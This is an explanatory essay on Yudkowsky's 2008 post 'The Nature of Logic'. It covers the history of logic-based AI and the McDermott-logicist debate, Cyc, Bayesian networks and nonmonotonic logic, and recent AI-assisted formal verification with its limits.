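# Yudkowsky's "The Nature of Logic" and the limits of logic-based AI

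## Logic-based AI and the 2008 post

*The Nature of Logic* is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of advanced AI. He published it on 15 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and it later appeared on LessWrong, the forum he founded the following year. The post is about logic-based AI, which stores knowledge as logical statements and reasons by deriving new ones. Researchers worked on such systems for decades without achieving general intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that formal logic preserves truth from one statement to the next, and that this is a small part of thinking. In his view, the failure is evidence against one design for AI, but not against mathematics or reason.

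Logic-based AI is the central part of a wider tradition that the philosopher John Haugeland named "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI) in 1985. By then its practitioners were already arguing about how much logic could do, and much of Yudkowsky's 2008 post has a counterpart in that argument.

### How a logical database works

First-order logic is a formal language of objects, properties, relations and the words "all" and "some", with fixed rules for deriving statements from statements. Yudkowsky's example is the oldest one in the textbooks. In his notation it takes three lines:

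```
|- human(Socrates)
|- \x.(human(x) -> mortal(x))
|- mortal(Socrates)
```

The sign `|-` marks a statement that the system asserts, and `\x.` means "for all x". A person types in the first two lines, and the program produces the third in two steps. First it replaces x with "Socrates" in the second line, which gives human(Socrates) -> mortal(Socrates). Then, because the left side of that arrow is already a statement in the database, the program can write down the right side. A chain of steps like these is a derivation.

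Both steps depend only on the form of the statements. If the operator had typed "blorp" for "human" throughout, the program would have reached the same third line. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 15.1*, illustrate this with a program that receives two facts, that Kim is in room 123 and that room 123 is part of the computer science building, plus a rule linking "in" and "part of". The program derives that Kim is in the building. The meanings of "Kim" and "in" exist only in the users' minds, and the program doesn't use them in the derivation.

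The reason to trust the output depends on the idea of a model, which in logic means a particular collection of objects and properties in which each statement is either true or false. In Yudkowsky's example with colored shapes, the rules derive "all green objects are soft" from "all green objects are round" and "all round objects are soft". One model is a tray that holds a green rubber ball, a red rubber ball and a blue wooden block. Both premises are true of this tray, and so is the conclusion. Adding a green wooden block makes the first premise and the conclusion false. The derivation is still valid, because it covers only trays for which both premises are true.

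This is called truth preservation, which means that a rule's conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true. A University of Auckland lecture on the predicate calculus (another name for this kind of logic) defines logical consequence in the same way, using "interpretation" to mean a model. This guarantee covers every possible tray, so nobody has to inspect them all, and it still holds after a million steps. But it depends on the premises being true of the tray on the table, which the rules can't establish.

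### The logicists and their critics

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed in the late 1950s to put common sense into this form. His paper *Programs with Common Sense* described an "advice taker", a program that would hold everyday facts as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. In his main example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given some facts about desks, cars and driving, the program should derive that he ought to walk to his car and drive there. The idea was attractive because people could improve such a program by telling it another fact, without rewriting it.

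Patrick Hayes wanted to do this on a much larger scale. In his *Naive Physics Manifesto* of 1978, he complained that AI researchers kept to toy problems and called on them to write down in logic what everybody knows about the physical world, such as how liquids behave and what happens when things fall. He thought they could work out later how a program would use this knowledge.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, belonged to the same camp. Reichgelt (1987) lists him among the "logicists" with Hayes, McCarthy and others, in a review of *A Critique of Pure Reason*, the paper in which McDermott broke with them. *Computational Intelligence* published the paper in 1987 with a set of replies. McDermott described the logicist position fairly before attacking it. According to his outline, which Bobrow and Stefik (1987) quote in *Searching Beyond Reason*, almost everyone in AI accepts that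 programs need a lot of knowledge, and the logicist adds that researchers "can and should write down" that knowledge before they write the programs. This plan works only if much of the reasoning from those facts to useful conclusions is deductive, and McDermott had come to think that it isn't. One disputed case was an empty soda cup, from which a person infers how the cup came to be empty. Many other histories could have left the same cup, so the conclusion is not true in every model in which the premises are, and no truth-preserving rule can derive it.

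Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's attack, which he summarized as aimed at the views "that most reasoning is deductive" and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, joked about McDermott's change of heart by bringing up the ex-Communist who is more anti-Communist than a born conservative, but conceded that McDermott was "too reasonable a fellow" to go that far against logic.

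McCarthy conceded a surprising amount in his defense, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the inference from the soda cup includes something besides deduction, though he held that deduction is also essential to it. He thought Hayes's formalism was on the wrong track and said that even the toy worlds still had serious unsolved problems. He also gave formal calculation a modest place, describing such calculations as islands in a sea of common-sense physics. For example, if someone drops a barometer off a building and times the fall, the formula s = ½gt² gives the height, about 44 meters for a three-second fall. But one needs common sense to pick that formula out of all of physics and to decide what to time with the watch.

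McCarthy would not give up on using logic for common sense. He called logic "the only game in town". The study of nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion, was less than ten years old, and his own group had just solved a puzzle that McDermott had raised against it. McCarthy said the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise", and he bet that anyone who tried to build a new formalism for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. This defense is stronger than it may look, because McCarthy could accept that deduction was not enough, as McDermott had shown, and still ask what the alternative was.

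Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik, of the research laboratory Xerox PARC, thought that McDermott had been too gentle. They wrote that logic helps a programmer in only one way, by making soundness explicit, so that anyone can check that each step follows. Deduction does not generate candidate steps toward a solution or rank them. Bobrow and Stefik proposed studying search, meaning methods for exploring possible steps, and guiding it with knowledge about which steps tend to succeed. They also rejected the plan of writing the knowledge first and the program later. People who built expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules of thumb, kept discovering that much of what the specialist knew was in no textbook. They found the gaps by running the program and comparing its behavior with the expert's. Logic would still be used to show people how the steps in a finished line of reasoning fit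 together.

Doyle reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argued that an inference is something an agent does, and that most of the deductions an agent could make at any moment are a waste of time. Which ones are worth making depends on what the agent wants, so two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations.

Yudkowsky does not mention any of this in *The Nature of Logic*, but he makes several of the same points, above all that logic is better at checking a step than at choosing one. He differs in what he puts in logic's place. McDermott feared that giving up logic would leave only programming, with no principles behind it, and Bobrow and Stefik replied that programming can have principles of its own. Yudkowsky turns instead to more mathematics, in the form of probability theory, and refers readers to Judea Pearl's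 *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), published the year after the exchange, for the details. The logicists and their critics were deciding what to work on next, whereas Yudkowsky is writing for lay readers who have heard that logic failed and have drawn a conclusion about reason in general.

### "Selling Nonapples" and the rest of the series

AI Alignment Forum's *On Designing AI (Sequence)* lists the post as the fourth of eight essays that LessWrong's wiki later grouped together. GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the first seven between 10 and 18 November 2008. *Selling Nonapples* came two days before *The Nature of Logic*, and *Logical or Connectionist AI?* came two days after it. In that sequel, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an AI researcher must choose between logical systems and neural networks.

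He also presented the post as a follow-up to *The Parable of Hemlock*, from February 2008. In the parable, a student of philosophy assures an onlooker that Socrates will die of the hemlock, because all men are mortal by definition. Socrates drinks it and survives, and the student concludes that he must not be a man. If mortality is part of the definition of "man", nobody can know that Socrates is a man until he has died, so the syllogism is useless for predicting his death. Yudkowsky sums this up in a line of verse: "So logic never tells you where you live." The guarantee is again conditional, since a derivation holds both in worlds where hemlock is poison and in worlds where it is a treat, so we can't use it to find out which kind we live in.

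*Selling Nonapples* compares two roboticists. Rodney Brooks built robots out of many small modules that react to their surroundings, with no central model of the world and no central planner, a design he called the subsumption architecture. When one of his insect-like robots hits an obstacle with its leg, it lifts the leg higher without representing the obstacle or planning a way around it. Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team whose driverless car, Stanley, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 212 km desert race on a course the teams first saw two hours before the start. Yudkowsky recalls that Thrun attributed the win to combining uncertain readings from many sensors in a common language of probability.

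Thrun had earlier written CES, a programming language with probability distributions built in. It also let the programmer leave gaps in the code for the system to fill by training on examples. He used it to write a mail-delivery robot program in 137 lines, which needed less than two hours of training, and to cut a 5,000-line program for working out a robot's position to 52 lines. Yudkowsky argues that CES saves work because it commits the programmer to something definite. Brooks's architecture, he says, is defined mostly by what it leaves out, such as synchrony, a central model and planning, so the programmer has to supply by hand all the order these would have provided. He compares this to a wagon-builder whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire and who resolves to build the next one out of "nonwood". There is no such material, just as there are no "nonapples" for a merchant to stock. He concludes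 that many supposed choices of method are "just protests".

The argument's claims about robotics are shakier than its general lesson. Yudkowsky granted that the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from Brooks's company, had probably earned more than the race's prize money. One reader reported hearing from a robotics researcher that all the top robot-soccer teams used subsumption because it was the simplest way to program many things, and Yudkowsky replied that he would hold his view less confidently until he knew more. Another reader could find no mention of CES in the paper on Stanley. A third objected that Brooks had built working robots, so he must have had a real architecture. This seems right, because modules that react and interrupt one another are a definite proposal, whatever its merits. Hanson's example from economics illustrates the lesson better. He commented that people who think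 standard economics has failed keep proposing "non-equilibrium" or "non-selfish" versions of it, which specifies very little about the new theory.

The moral is also close to McCarthy's 1986 challenge, since both men held that rejecting a method is not the same as offering one. They disagreed about whether anyone had met the challenge. McCarthy saw no rival to logic, while Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, thought there was one for reasoning under uncertainty.

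Yudkowsky (1998) had already rejected both main camps in AI in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a mailing-list message of 14 September 1998. He described classical AI as the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by high-level rules, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so it has to be caught in a neural net. "Both paradigms are flat wrong," he wrote. He would let his own AI use classical methods roughly as a person uses a pocket calculator. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had also refused both sides in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, published in *AI Magazine* in 1991. Yudkowsky's message proposed instead that people would have to program thought by hand, with a great deal of hard work. That proposal has aged badly, since the strongest AI systems of today got their abilities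 from training.

### The popular story

In *The Nature of Logic*, Yudkowsky argues against people who have heard that AI researchers tried logic and that it didn't work. These people, who are neither logicists nor connectionists, take the failure as evidence that reason itself is inadequate, and they say that machines need emotion. He suspects that the idea comes from Spock, the *Star Trek* character who prizes logic and suppresses his feelings, which makes "logical" and "emotional" look like the only two ways a mind can be.

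The popular story that AI needs emotion resembles a more respectable claim. Doyle held that beliefs without motives give an agent no reason to draw one conclusion before another, which a person might loosely call a need for emotion. But Doyle wanted to add a formal theory of preferences and plans to the theory of beliefs, which means more reasoning about reasoning. In the popular version, "emotional" means little beyond "not logical", so a programmer who set out to build an emotional AI on that advice would still not know what to build. The story also depends on the assumption that a program which derives mortal(Socrates) was doing most of what a reasoning person does, while Yudkowsky thinks it was doing very little of it.

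## How much of the reasoning a logical database does

Yudkowsky's main illustration is a story in which the program does its job perfectly. Socrates is about to drink hemlock, and somebody with a logical database saves him. *The Nature of Logic* goes through what has to happen:

1. A person picks Socrates out of the scene as a single stable thing and decides, from his shape and clothes, that he is a human.
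2. The person types human(Socrates) into the database.
3. **The program derives mortal(Socrates).** It does nothing else in the story.
4. The person reads the screen and takes the line to mean that the man over there can die of what is in the cup.
5. The person would rather he lived, and works out a way to stop him.
6. The person knocks the cup out of his hand.

People had also done a lot of work before the program started. They had to notice that certain things in the world wear clothes, talk and resemble one another, decide to group them into a category, and find out that members of this category die of hemlock. The program received all this as one typed line, "all humans are mortal". That line was its only information about humans, so it could draw only one conclusion.

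As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

- Saving Socrates takes perception, classification, interpretation, values, planning and movement, as well as deduction.
- The program performs only the deduction.
- The deduction is a minute share of the total work.
- Therefore, we can infer very little about the whole process from the merits or failings of the program.

Yudkowsky adds that one step of valid deduction doesn't make the whole process certain. The person may mistake a statue for Socrates or make a typo. If the rescue fails because of such an error, nobody should blame reason.

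The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Yudkowsky admits that his example is contrived. It uses one fact and one rule, which is about the smallest deduction possible. He himself recommends logic for proving that a computer chip multiplies correctly, which takes an enormous deduction. So the story shows that a program's share of the reasoning can be tiny, but not that it stays tiny when the database holds millions of statements.

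He also rejects the stronger charge that deduction does no work because it only yields what we already know. He calls this "too severe" and grants the program a "quantum" of cognitive labor. *The Parable of Hemlock*, which Read the Sequences reprints, illustrates why. The rules of arithmetic already settle whether 29,384,209 is prime, but a person who accepts those rules doesn't automatically know the answer. Finding it by trial division may take a little over 700 divisions, one for each prime up to the number's square root, which is about 5,420.

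### Why a definition can't predict the death

If men are mortal by definition, as the student in the parable insists, nobody can justify entering human(Socrates) into the database until Socrates has died. His fluent Greek, red blood and even human DNA are not enough, because none of them is logically equivalent to mortality. The database has a rule about humans but no fact to apply it to, so it cannot conclude anything about Socrates before he dies.

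Now suppose people learned that "all humans are mortal" by watching. Yudkowsky imagines an observer who has seen thirty toga-wearing, talking creatures drink hemlock and soon fall over. This observer can recognize Socrates as human on sight and predict his death, but the rule is now a guess. Laplace's rule of succession, one standard way to estimate a probability from such observations, gives the prediction a probability of 31/32, or about 97 percent. The student wanted a prediction as certain as a definition, and neither reading gives him one.

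Yudkowsky backs this up with the Bayesian definition of evidence, under which an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an onlooker gives Socrates a 90 percent chance of dying and then checks that the syllogism is valid. It is valid whether he dies or not, so the probability stays at 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9. If Socrates starts to stagger, and staggering is eight times as likely in a dying man, the probability rises to 72/73, or nearly 99 percent.

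One commenter on the parable objected that logic is always conditional and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted people to use less of it. He did not, and he says in the parable that logic can show us what our guesses jointly predict, which is useful when the guesses are good. The objection is still a fair defense of the logicists. McCarthy would have entered "all humans are mortal" as an ordinary fact about the world, open to correction, and he did not make the student's mistake.

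### Renaming the symbols

A related criticism concerns what the program's words mean. McDermott proposed a test for this in 1976, eleven years before he broke with the logicists. Programs of the time would store an idea such as "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labeled points. McDermott suggested replacing a key label with a meaningless one, such as G1073, and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* takes the idea further and replaces all the English names. Done to the Socrates database, it gives:

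```
|- G1072(G1071)
|- \x.(G1072(x) -> G1073(x))
|- G1073(G1071)
```

As in the "blorp" example, the program runs exactly as before, but a stranger couldn't tell whether these lines are about philosophers or hamburgers. Yudkowsky points out that the names "don't grow back". Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognize the next beaver even after forgetting the word. The program has no such experience, so a person has to retype any fact that gets deleted.

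Small databases are the most likely to fail this test. Given a million statements about G1071 and its neighbors, a patient reader might work out what many of the symbols stood for, much as a codebreaker solves a substitution cipher. A large enough database could therefore answer part of the complaint, but its size wouldn't help the program pick Socrates out of a crowd.

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* makes the same criticism with a parable about a world where nobody understands arithmetic. Experts there build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, so a machine that can recite "seven plus six is thirteen" gives an error for two hundred plus two hundred. The experts keep entering more sums and arguing about whether machines can really add, but their problem is that they don't understand how addition works.

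### Hanson's defense of Cyc

In December 2008 these arguments came up in an exchange about Cyc, a database of common sense that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his team had been writing by hand, in logical form, since 1984. Yudkowsky had remarked in passing that Lenat was "wasting his life" on it. Hanson asked why Lenat's theory was wrong, and Yudkowsky replied with a list of his own posts, including *The Nature of Logic*. Hanson then wrote *I Heart Cyc*, which Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues later included in the book of the AI-Foom debate, which was about how suddenly AI might improve itself.

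Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of the posts on the list. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that searched for new rules of thumb, and had concluded that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He therefore thought people should type in knowledge until a program had enough to ask good questions, read, and learn the rest for itself. The program would only play back what people had told it until then. Hanson thought that Cyc's knowledge was valuable whatever one thought of its design, and that any serious AI project should want to import it. He did not expect human-level AI from Cyc soon, because it still held only a small part of common sense.

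This is a good reply to the hemlock story. Yudkowsky showed how little a program does when it has one fact about humans, whereas Lenat's claim was about a program that has millions of facts. Deduction does become more productive as a database grows. Suppose Cyc's staff enter 10,000 groups of animals and plants, plus the rule that two groups share no members unless the database lists one as part of the other. The program can then derive nearly 50 million statements such as "no mouse is a moose" from those 10,001 entries.

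Even so, Cyc did not become the "knowledge pump" Lenat had expected, a database that would learn by reading and by running its own experiments. According to the summary in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay in the form of an obituary, estimates that after 40 years the project had produced 30 million rules, cost $200 million and taken 2,000 person-years of work. That averages about 60 rules per person per working day, at a little under seven dollars each.

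The verdict on Cyc rests partly on missing evidence, because Lenat's company, Cycorp, was secretive and Cyc never ran on public benchmarks. The company also stayed in business and sold products for tasks such as combining data from different sources, much like those of IBM or Oracle. But if it had built a machine that could read and learn for itself, it would have had every reason to show it at some point in forty years.

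Hanson also expected AI that could use Cyc to arrive well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. One reader replied that this couldn't be taken for granted, and was right, since today's leading AI models learned mostly from ordinary text. Lenat seems to have been right that a capable AI would need to know a great deal first, but wrong that people would have to enter that knowledge by hand. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge, similar to Cyc, as a goal that persists in the field.

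### Finding a proof and checking one

Hardly any of the 50 million statements that the program could derive in the mouse-and-moose example are worth deriving at a given moment, and the rules of logic don't identify which ones. This is the second half of Yudkowsky's argument. A logical database can confirm that mortal(Socrates) follows from what it holds, but logic doesn't determine when to check this, such as when Socrates lifts the cup. Yudkowsky calls logical derivations "timeless and unprioritized". Cyc's engineers knew the problem well, and treated the search for long arguments as a separate job from deciding what the database should contain.

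Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the rules allow ten moves at each step. Checking the finished proof means looking at 20 steps. Finding it by blind search could mean trying 10^20 sequences, which would take about 3,000 years on a computer that tries a billion per second.

In 2008 people chose most of the lemmas, the intermediate statements proved on the way to a main result. Yudkowsky wrote that proving a chip correct required "a human alongside to suggest the lemmas", which was fair at the time. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes seL4, a project to prove the core of an operating system correct. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program, and they wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*,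 put seL4 at about 8,700 lines of code, so the proof ran to more than 170,000 lines.

AI models took over this work in stages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it.

By October 2026 the scale was very different. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash, can't establish that no crashes remain.

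Claude's proofs do that, within limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 of the places where these tests feed data into the libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

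Smith puts the proof text at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, speaks of a billion. Reading even 180 million lines at one line per second without a break would take a person more than five years, so nobody was suggesting each lemma.

A smaller case from outside Anthropic is in some ways better evidence. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to turn a recent theorem in financial mathematics into a formal proof for Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). He chose a field he knew almost nothing about. His instructions were essentially a link to the article, frequent encouragement to keep going and an occasional suggestion to look in an archive of existing proofs. After three weeks he had a finished proof of over 100,000 lines. By his own account he was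 unable to discuss the mathematics, so he is very unlikely to have suggested the lemmas.

Claude had a human proof to work from there, as it did when it formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, another proof assistant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic acknowledges that the overall plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. The software libraries, however, came with tests but no proofs to follow. Yudkowsky's remark about lemmas, which was about this kind of work, is out of date.

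These systems depend on his distinction between finding and checking. The AI model proposes steps, and the proof assistant accepts or rejects them by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if the model "hallucinates", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker can be a small program that people examine once and then rely on for proofs that nobody will ever read. Yudkowsky was right that saying "Use logic!" would not solve the problem of searching for proofs. Researchers made progress by adding a different kind of system to do the searching.

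The checker's guarantee also has the same gap as in the hemlock story, where the program could not tell whether the man in the toga was Socrates. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The system received a deliberately wrong argument that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so there is no case in which the premise is true and the conclusion false, which makes the wrong answer a provable theorem. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem is no longer about the original problem.

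Similar mistakes happen with software. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the program Etcd keeps copies of its data in agreement, Claude returned roughly the textbook version of the method from a published paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but around 46 percent for matching the code. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust to prove them. The library project worked on compiled code, so nobody had to trust the compiler, but it still relied on a hand-made description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

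## Exact categories, uncertain premises and withdrawn conclusions

*The Nature of Logic* explains why a processor is easier to describe correctly than Socrates is. Yudkowsky's example of a good use for logic is checking a chip with a hundred million transistors, whose maker wants to avoid a recall over a multiplication bug. Engineers start from physics and write down statements such as "whenever transistor X is 0 at time T, transistor Y is 1 at time T+1". A program then derives a statement that describes binary multiplication. If the real chip behaves as the engineers' statements describe, it must multiply correctly.

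Testing could never establish that a chip multiplies every pair of 64-bit numbers correctly. There are 2^128 such pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tried a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. An engineer can instead prove that the chip is correct by dividing it into parts. A multiplier consists largely of one-bit adders, each of which takes two binary digits and a carry, so each adder has only eight possible inputs. The engineer can check those eight cases once and then prove, for all pairs of numbers, that a row of adders gives the right sum whenever each adder works and passes its carry to the next.

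Transistors suit logical treatment because they fall into what Yudkowsky calls crisp categories, whose boundaries are so sharp that each thing plainly belongs or does not. Suppose the tray of colored shapes from the start of the post's argument also holds a turquoise ball, which a detector may register as green at one moment and not green the next. "All green objects are round" then has no settled truth value, and the tray is no longer a model in the logician's sense. Human beings pose the same kind of problem, since whether Socrates is "vulnerable to hemlock" depends on the dose and on whether he keeps it down.

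When LessWrong reran the post in 2012, one commenter found the chip an unsatisfactory example. In an older family of chips, a gate that outputs a 0 must keep its voltage below 0.4 volts, while the next gate accepts anything below 0.8 volts as a 0. The spare 0.4 volts absorbs noise and small defects. Transistors are crisp only because engineers leave these margins, and the commenter concluded that logic is good for systems that people built to suit it. This is true, but it limits logic less than it seems to, because people have deliberately given sharp boundaries to a great many things, including software, bank balances, chess positions and citizenship.

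### Long proofs and wide proofs

Long deductions can fail even with exact categories if the premises are sometimes false. Yudkowsky warns that a chain of a million derivations "won't work if the premises are only true 999 out of 1000 times", although ten steps would be all right. He is correct if every step uses a new premise and errors in the premises are independent. The probability that all the premises are true after n steps is then 0.999^n, which is 0.990 for ten steps, 0.37 for a thousand and about 3 × 10^-435 for a million.

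But a proof of a million steps may start from five premises and use them over and over. The steps themselves add no doubt, since each one preserves truth without exception. What counts is the number of uncertain premises, and the philosopher Ernest Adams found the exact relation in the 1960s. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. As Adams and Levine put the theorem, the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

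u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves this with a matchbox. The box has length 1 and holds two broken matches, whose lengths, 0.9 and 0.8, represent the probabilities of two premises. Laid end to end, the matches measure 1.7, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap is the probability that both premises are true. A conclusion that follows from them is true whenever both are, so its probability is at least 0.7. Its uncertainty is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. The same reasoning extends to more premises, whether or not they are independent.

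Five premises with a probability of 0.999 each therefore give a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.995, however long the proof. With a million such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1,000, so the premises guarantee nothing about the conclusion's probability. Edgington illustrates the worst case with a lottery of a million tickets. "Ticket 1 won't win" is almost certainly true, as is the same statement about each other ticket, but together these statements entail that no ticket will win.

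So Yudkowsky's warning applies to wide proofs, which depend on many doubtful premises, including the proof about his chip. For an engineer to be 99 percent sure through Adams's theorem that all hundred million transistors work, each transistor's chance of failure must be at most one in ten billion. But even in a wide proof, 3 × 10^-435 is only the probability that every premise is true, and the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. For example, a database that wrongly lists Socrates as a horse can still correctly derive that he is mortal.

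Longer deductions are less reliable when people carry them out, because people make mistakes. John Venn, in a passage that Cox quotes, included "a long and complicated deduction" among the cases where we can scarcely trust the result as much as the premises. Someone who makes one mistake per thousand steps is in roughly the position that Yudkowsky describes. A proof assistant removes most of that risk, but it doesn't make the premises any more certain.

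### Detachment and the burglar alarm

Logic allows a proved statement to be used without remembering how it was proved, a feature called detachment. Mathematics would be unworkable without it, because people would have to reread the proof of Pythagoras's theorem every time they used the theorem. But when a premise turns out to be false, detachment makes it difficult to find out which conclusions depended on it.

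Yudkowsky illustrates this with a burglar alarm. The alarm goes off, and the homeowner concludes that there is a burglar. Then she learns that there was an earthquake, which probably set off the alarm, so she should withdraw that conclusion. But if the police had told her about the burglar, the earthquake would be no reason to change her mind. The right response depends on why she believed there was a burglar, and detachment lets a system discard that information.

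First-order logic can't drop the burglar at all. A new premise can only rule out some of the models in which the old premises are true, and the conclusion stays true in the rest. In a later essay, *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, Yudkowsky shows what happens when a programmer tries to write the alarm story in logic anyway:

```
|- ALARM -> BURGLAR
|- EARTHQUAKE -> ALARM
|- (EARTHQUAKE & ALARM) -> NOT BURGLAR
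```

Yudkowsky calls this a contradiction. One reader objected that the three rules contradict each other only once an earthquake happens. If there is an earthquake, the second rule implies an alarm, the first then implies a burglar, and the third implies no burglar. On their own, the rules therefore prove that earthquakes never happen.

### The alarm as a Bayesian network

Yudkowsky prefers to use a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each variable has probabilities that depend on its direct causes. His source is Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, credits Pearl with the alarm example too.

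In the graph, one arrow runs from burglary to the alarm and another from earthquake to the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that burglars come on one night in 1,000 and earthquakes on two nights in 1,000, independently of each other, and that the alarm behaves like this:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | no | 0.94 |
| no | yes | 0.29 |
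| no | no | 0.001 |

In a million nights, the alarm will sound about 940 times with a burglar in the house. It will sound about 579 times because of an earthquake alone, and 997 times for no good reason. An owner who knows only that it sounded should therefore give a burglary a probability of 940/2,516, or 37 percent. If she then hears of an earthquake, she can ignore all the nights without one:

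P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.29) ≈ 0.003

The earthquake "explains away" the alarm, so the probability falls to 0.3 percent, which is still three times the figure for an ordinary night. With Yudkowsky's own figures in the later essay, it falls from 63 percent to 2 percent. Both answers come from the same table, so no rule for retracting conclusions is needed.

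Suppose the network has a third arrow, from burglary to a police report. The police report a burglary with probability 0.9 if there was one and 0.0001 if there wasn't. If the owner is traveling and gets the report, but doesn't know whether the alarm sounded, a burglary is 90 percent likely. News of an earthquake doesn't change that figure as long as she knows nothing about the alarm, because the only path between the two events in the graph runs through it. If she knew that the alarm had stayed silent, the report would make a burglary about 35 percent likely. If she knew that it had sounded, the probability would be 99.98 percent after the report and would fall to 97 percent after news of the earthquake. This last case is closest to the one in the post. The network handles it sensibly by slightly lowering the probability of a burglary, whereas a logical database would have to either keep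 the conclusion that there was a burglar or delete it.

These networks are also compact. The textbook's example has 30 yes-or-no variables with five direct causes each. The network needs 960 numbers, while a table of every combination would need more than a billion. If the graph has no loops, an algorithm can update each variable using only messages from its neighbors, and the time it takes to compute an exact answer grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Yudkowsky praises this algorithm as parallel, decentralized and provably correct.

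He limits his praise to "non-loopy networks", but a newcomer could easily miss how much that leaves out. Two diseases that share two symptoms already make a loop. For networks in general, exact inference is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Engineers often get good approximations by passing the messages around the loops anyway. According to the textbook, turbo decoding, a breakthrough in correcting errors in transmitted data, turned out to be this same computation.

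### What nonmonotonic logic does with the alarm

Yudkowsky writes that people "first tried to handle this problem with nonmonotonic logics" and that this caused huge problems for years. The order of events makes this less embarrassing for the logicists than it sounds. AI had earlier used probabilistic systems, but they fell out of favor in the early 1970s. Three founding papers of nonmonotonic logic came out in 1980, one by McCarthy, one by Raymond Reiter, and one by McDermott and Doyle. Pearl published his message-passing method for tree-shaped networks two years later, so that solution was not yet available to the logicists in 1980.

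Reiter's default logic is the easiest of the three to apply to the alarm. It adds rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with everything you believe, conclude C". One rule might be "if the alarm sounds, and it is consistent to suppose there was no earthquake, conclude that there is a burglar". Another would infer a burglar from a police report, with no mention of earthquakes. When the owner learns of an earthquake, the first rule no longer applies but the second still does, so she correctly withdraws the conclusion she drew from the alarm and keeps the one she drew from the police report.

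Yudkowsky also asks, "Wouldn't you want to keep track of which premises you'd used?" Doyle had published a system for this in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Doyle's truth maintenance system records what supports each belief, including the absence of other beliefs, and uses the record when a belief has to change. It would store two separate supports for the belief that there is a burglar, and learning of the earthquake would remove one of them. The post's alarm story is therefore a good argument against plain first-order logic but a poor one against the systems logicists had built by 1980.

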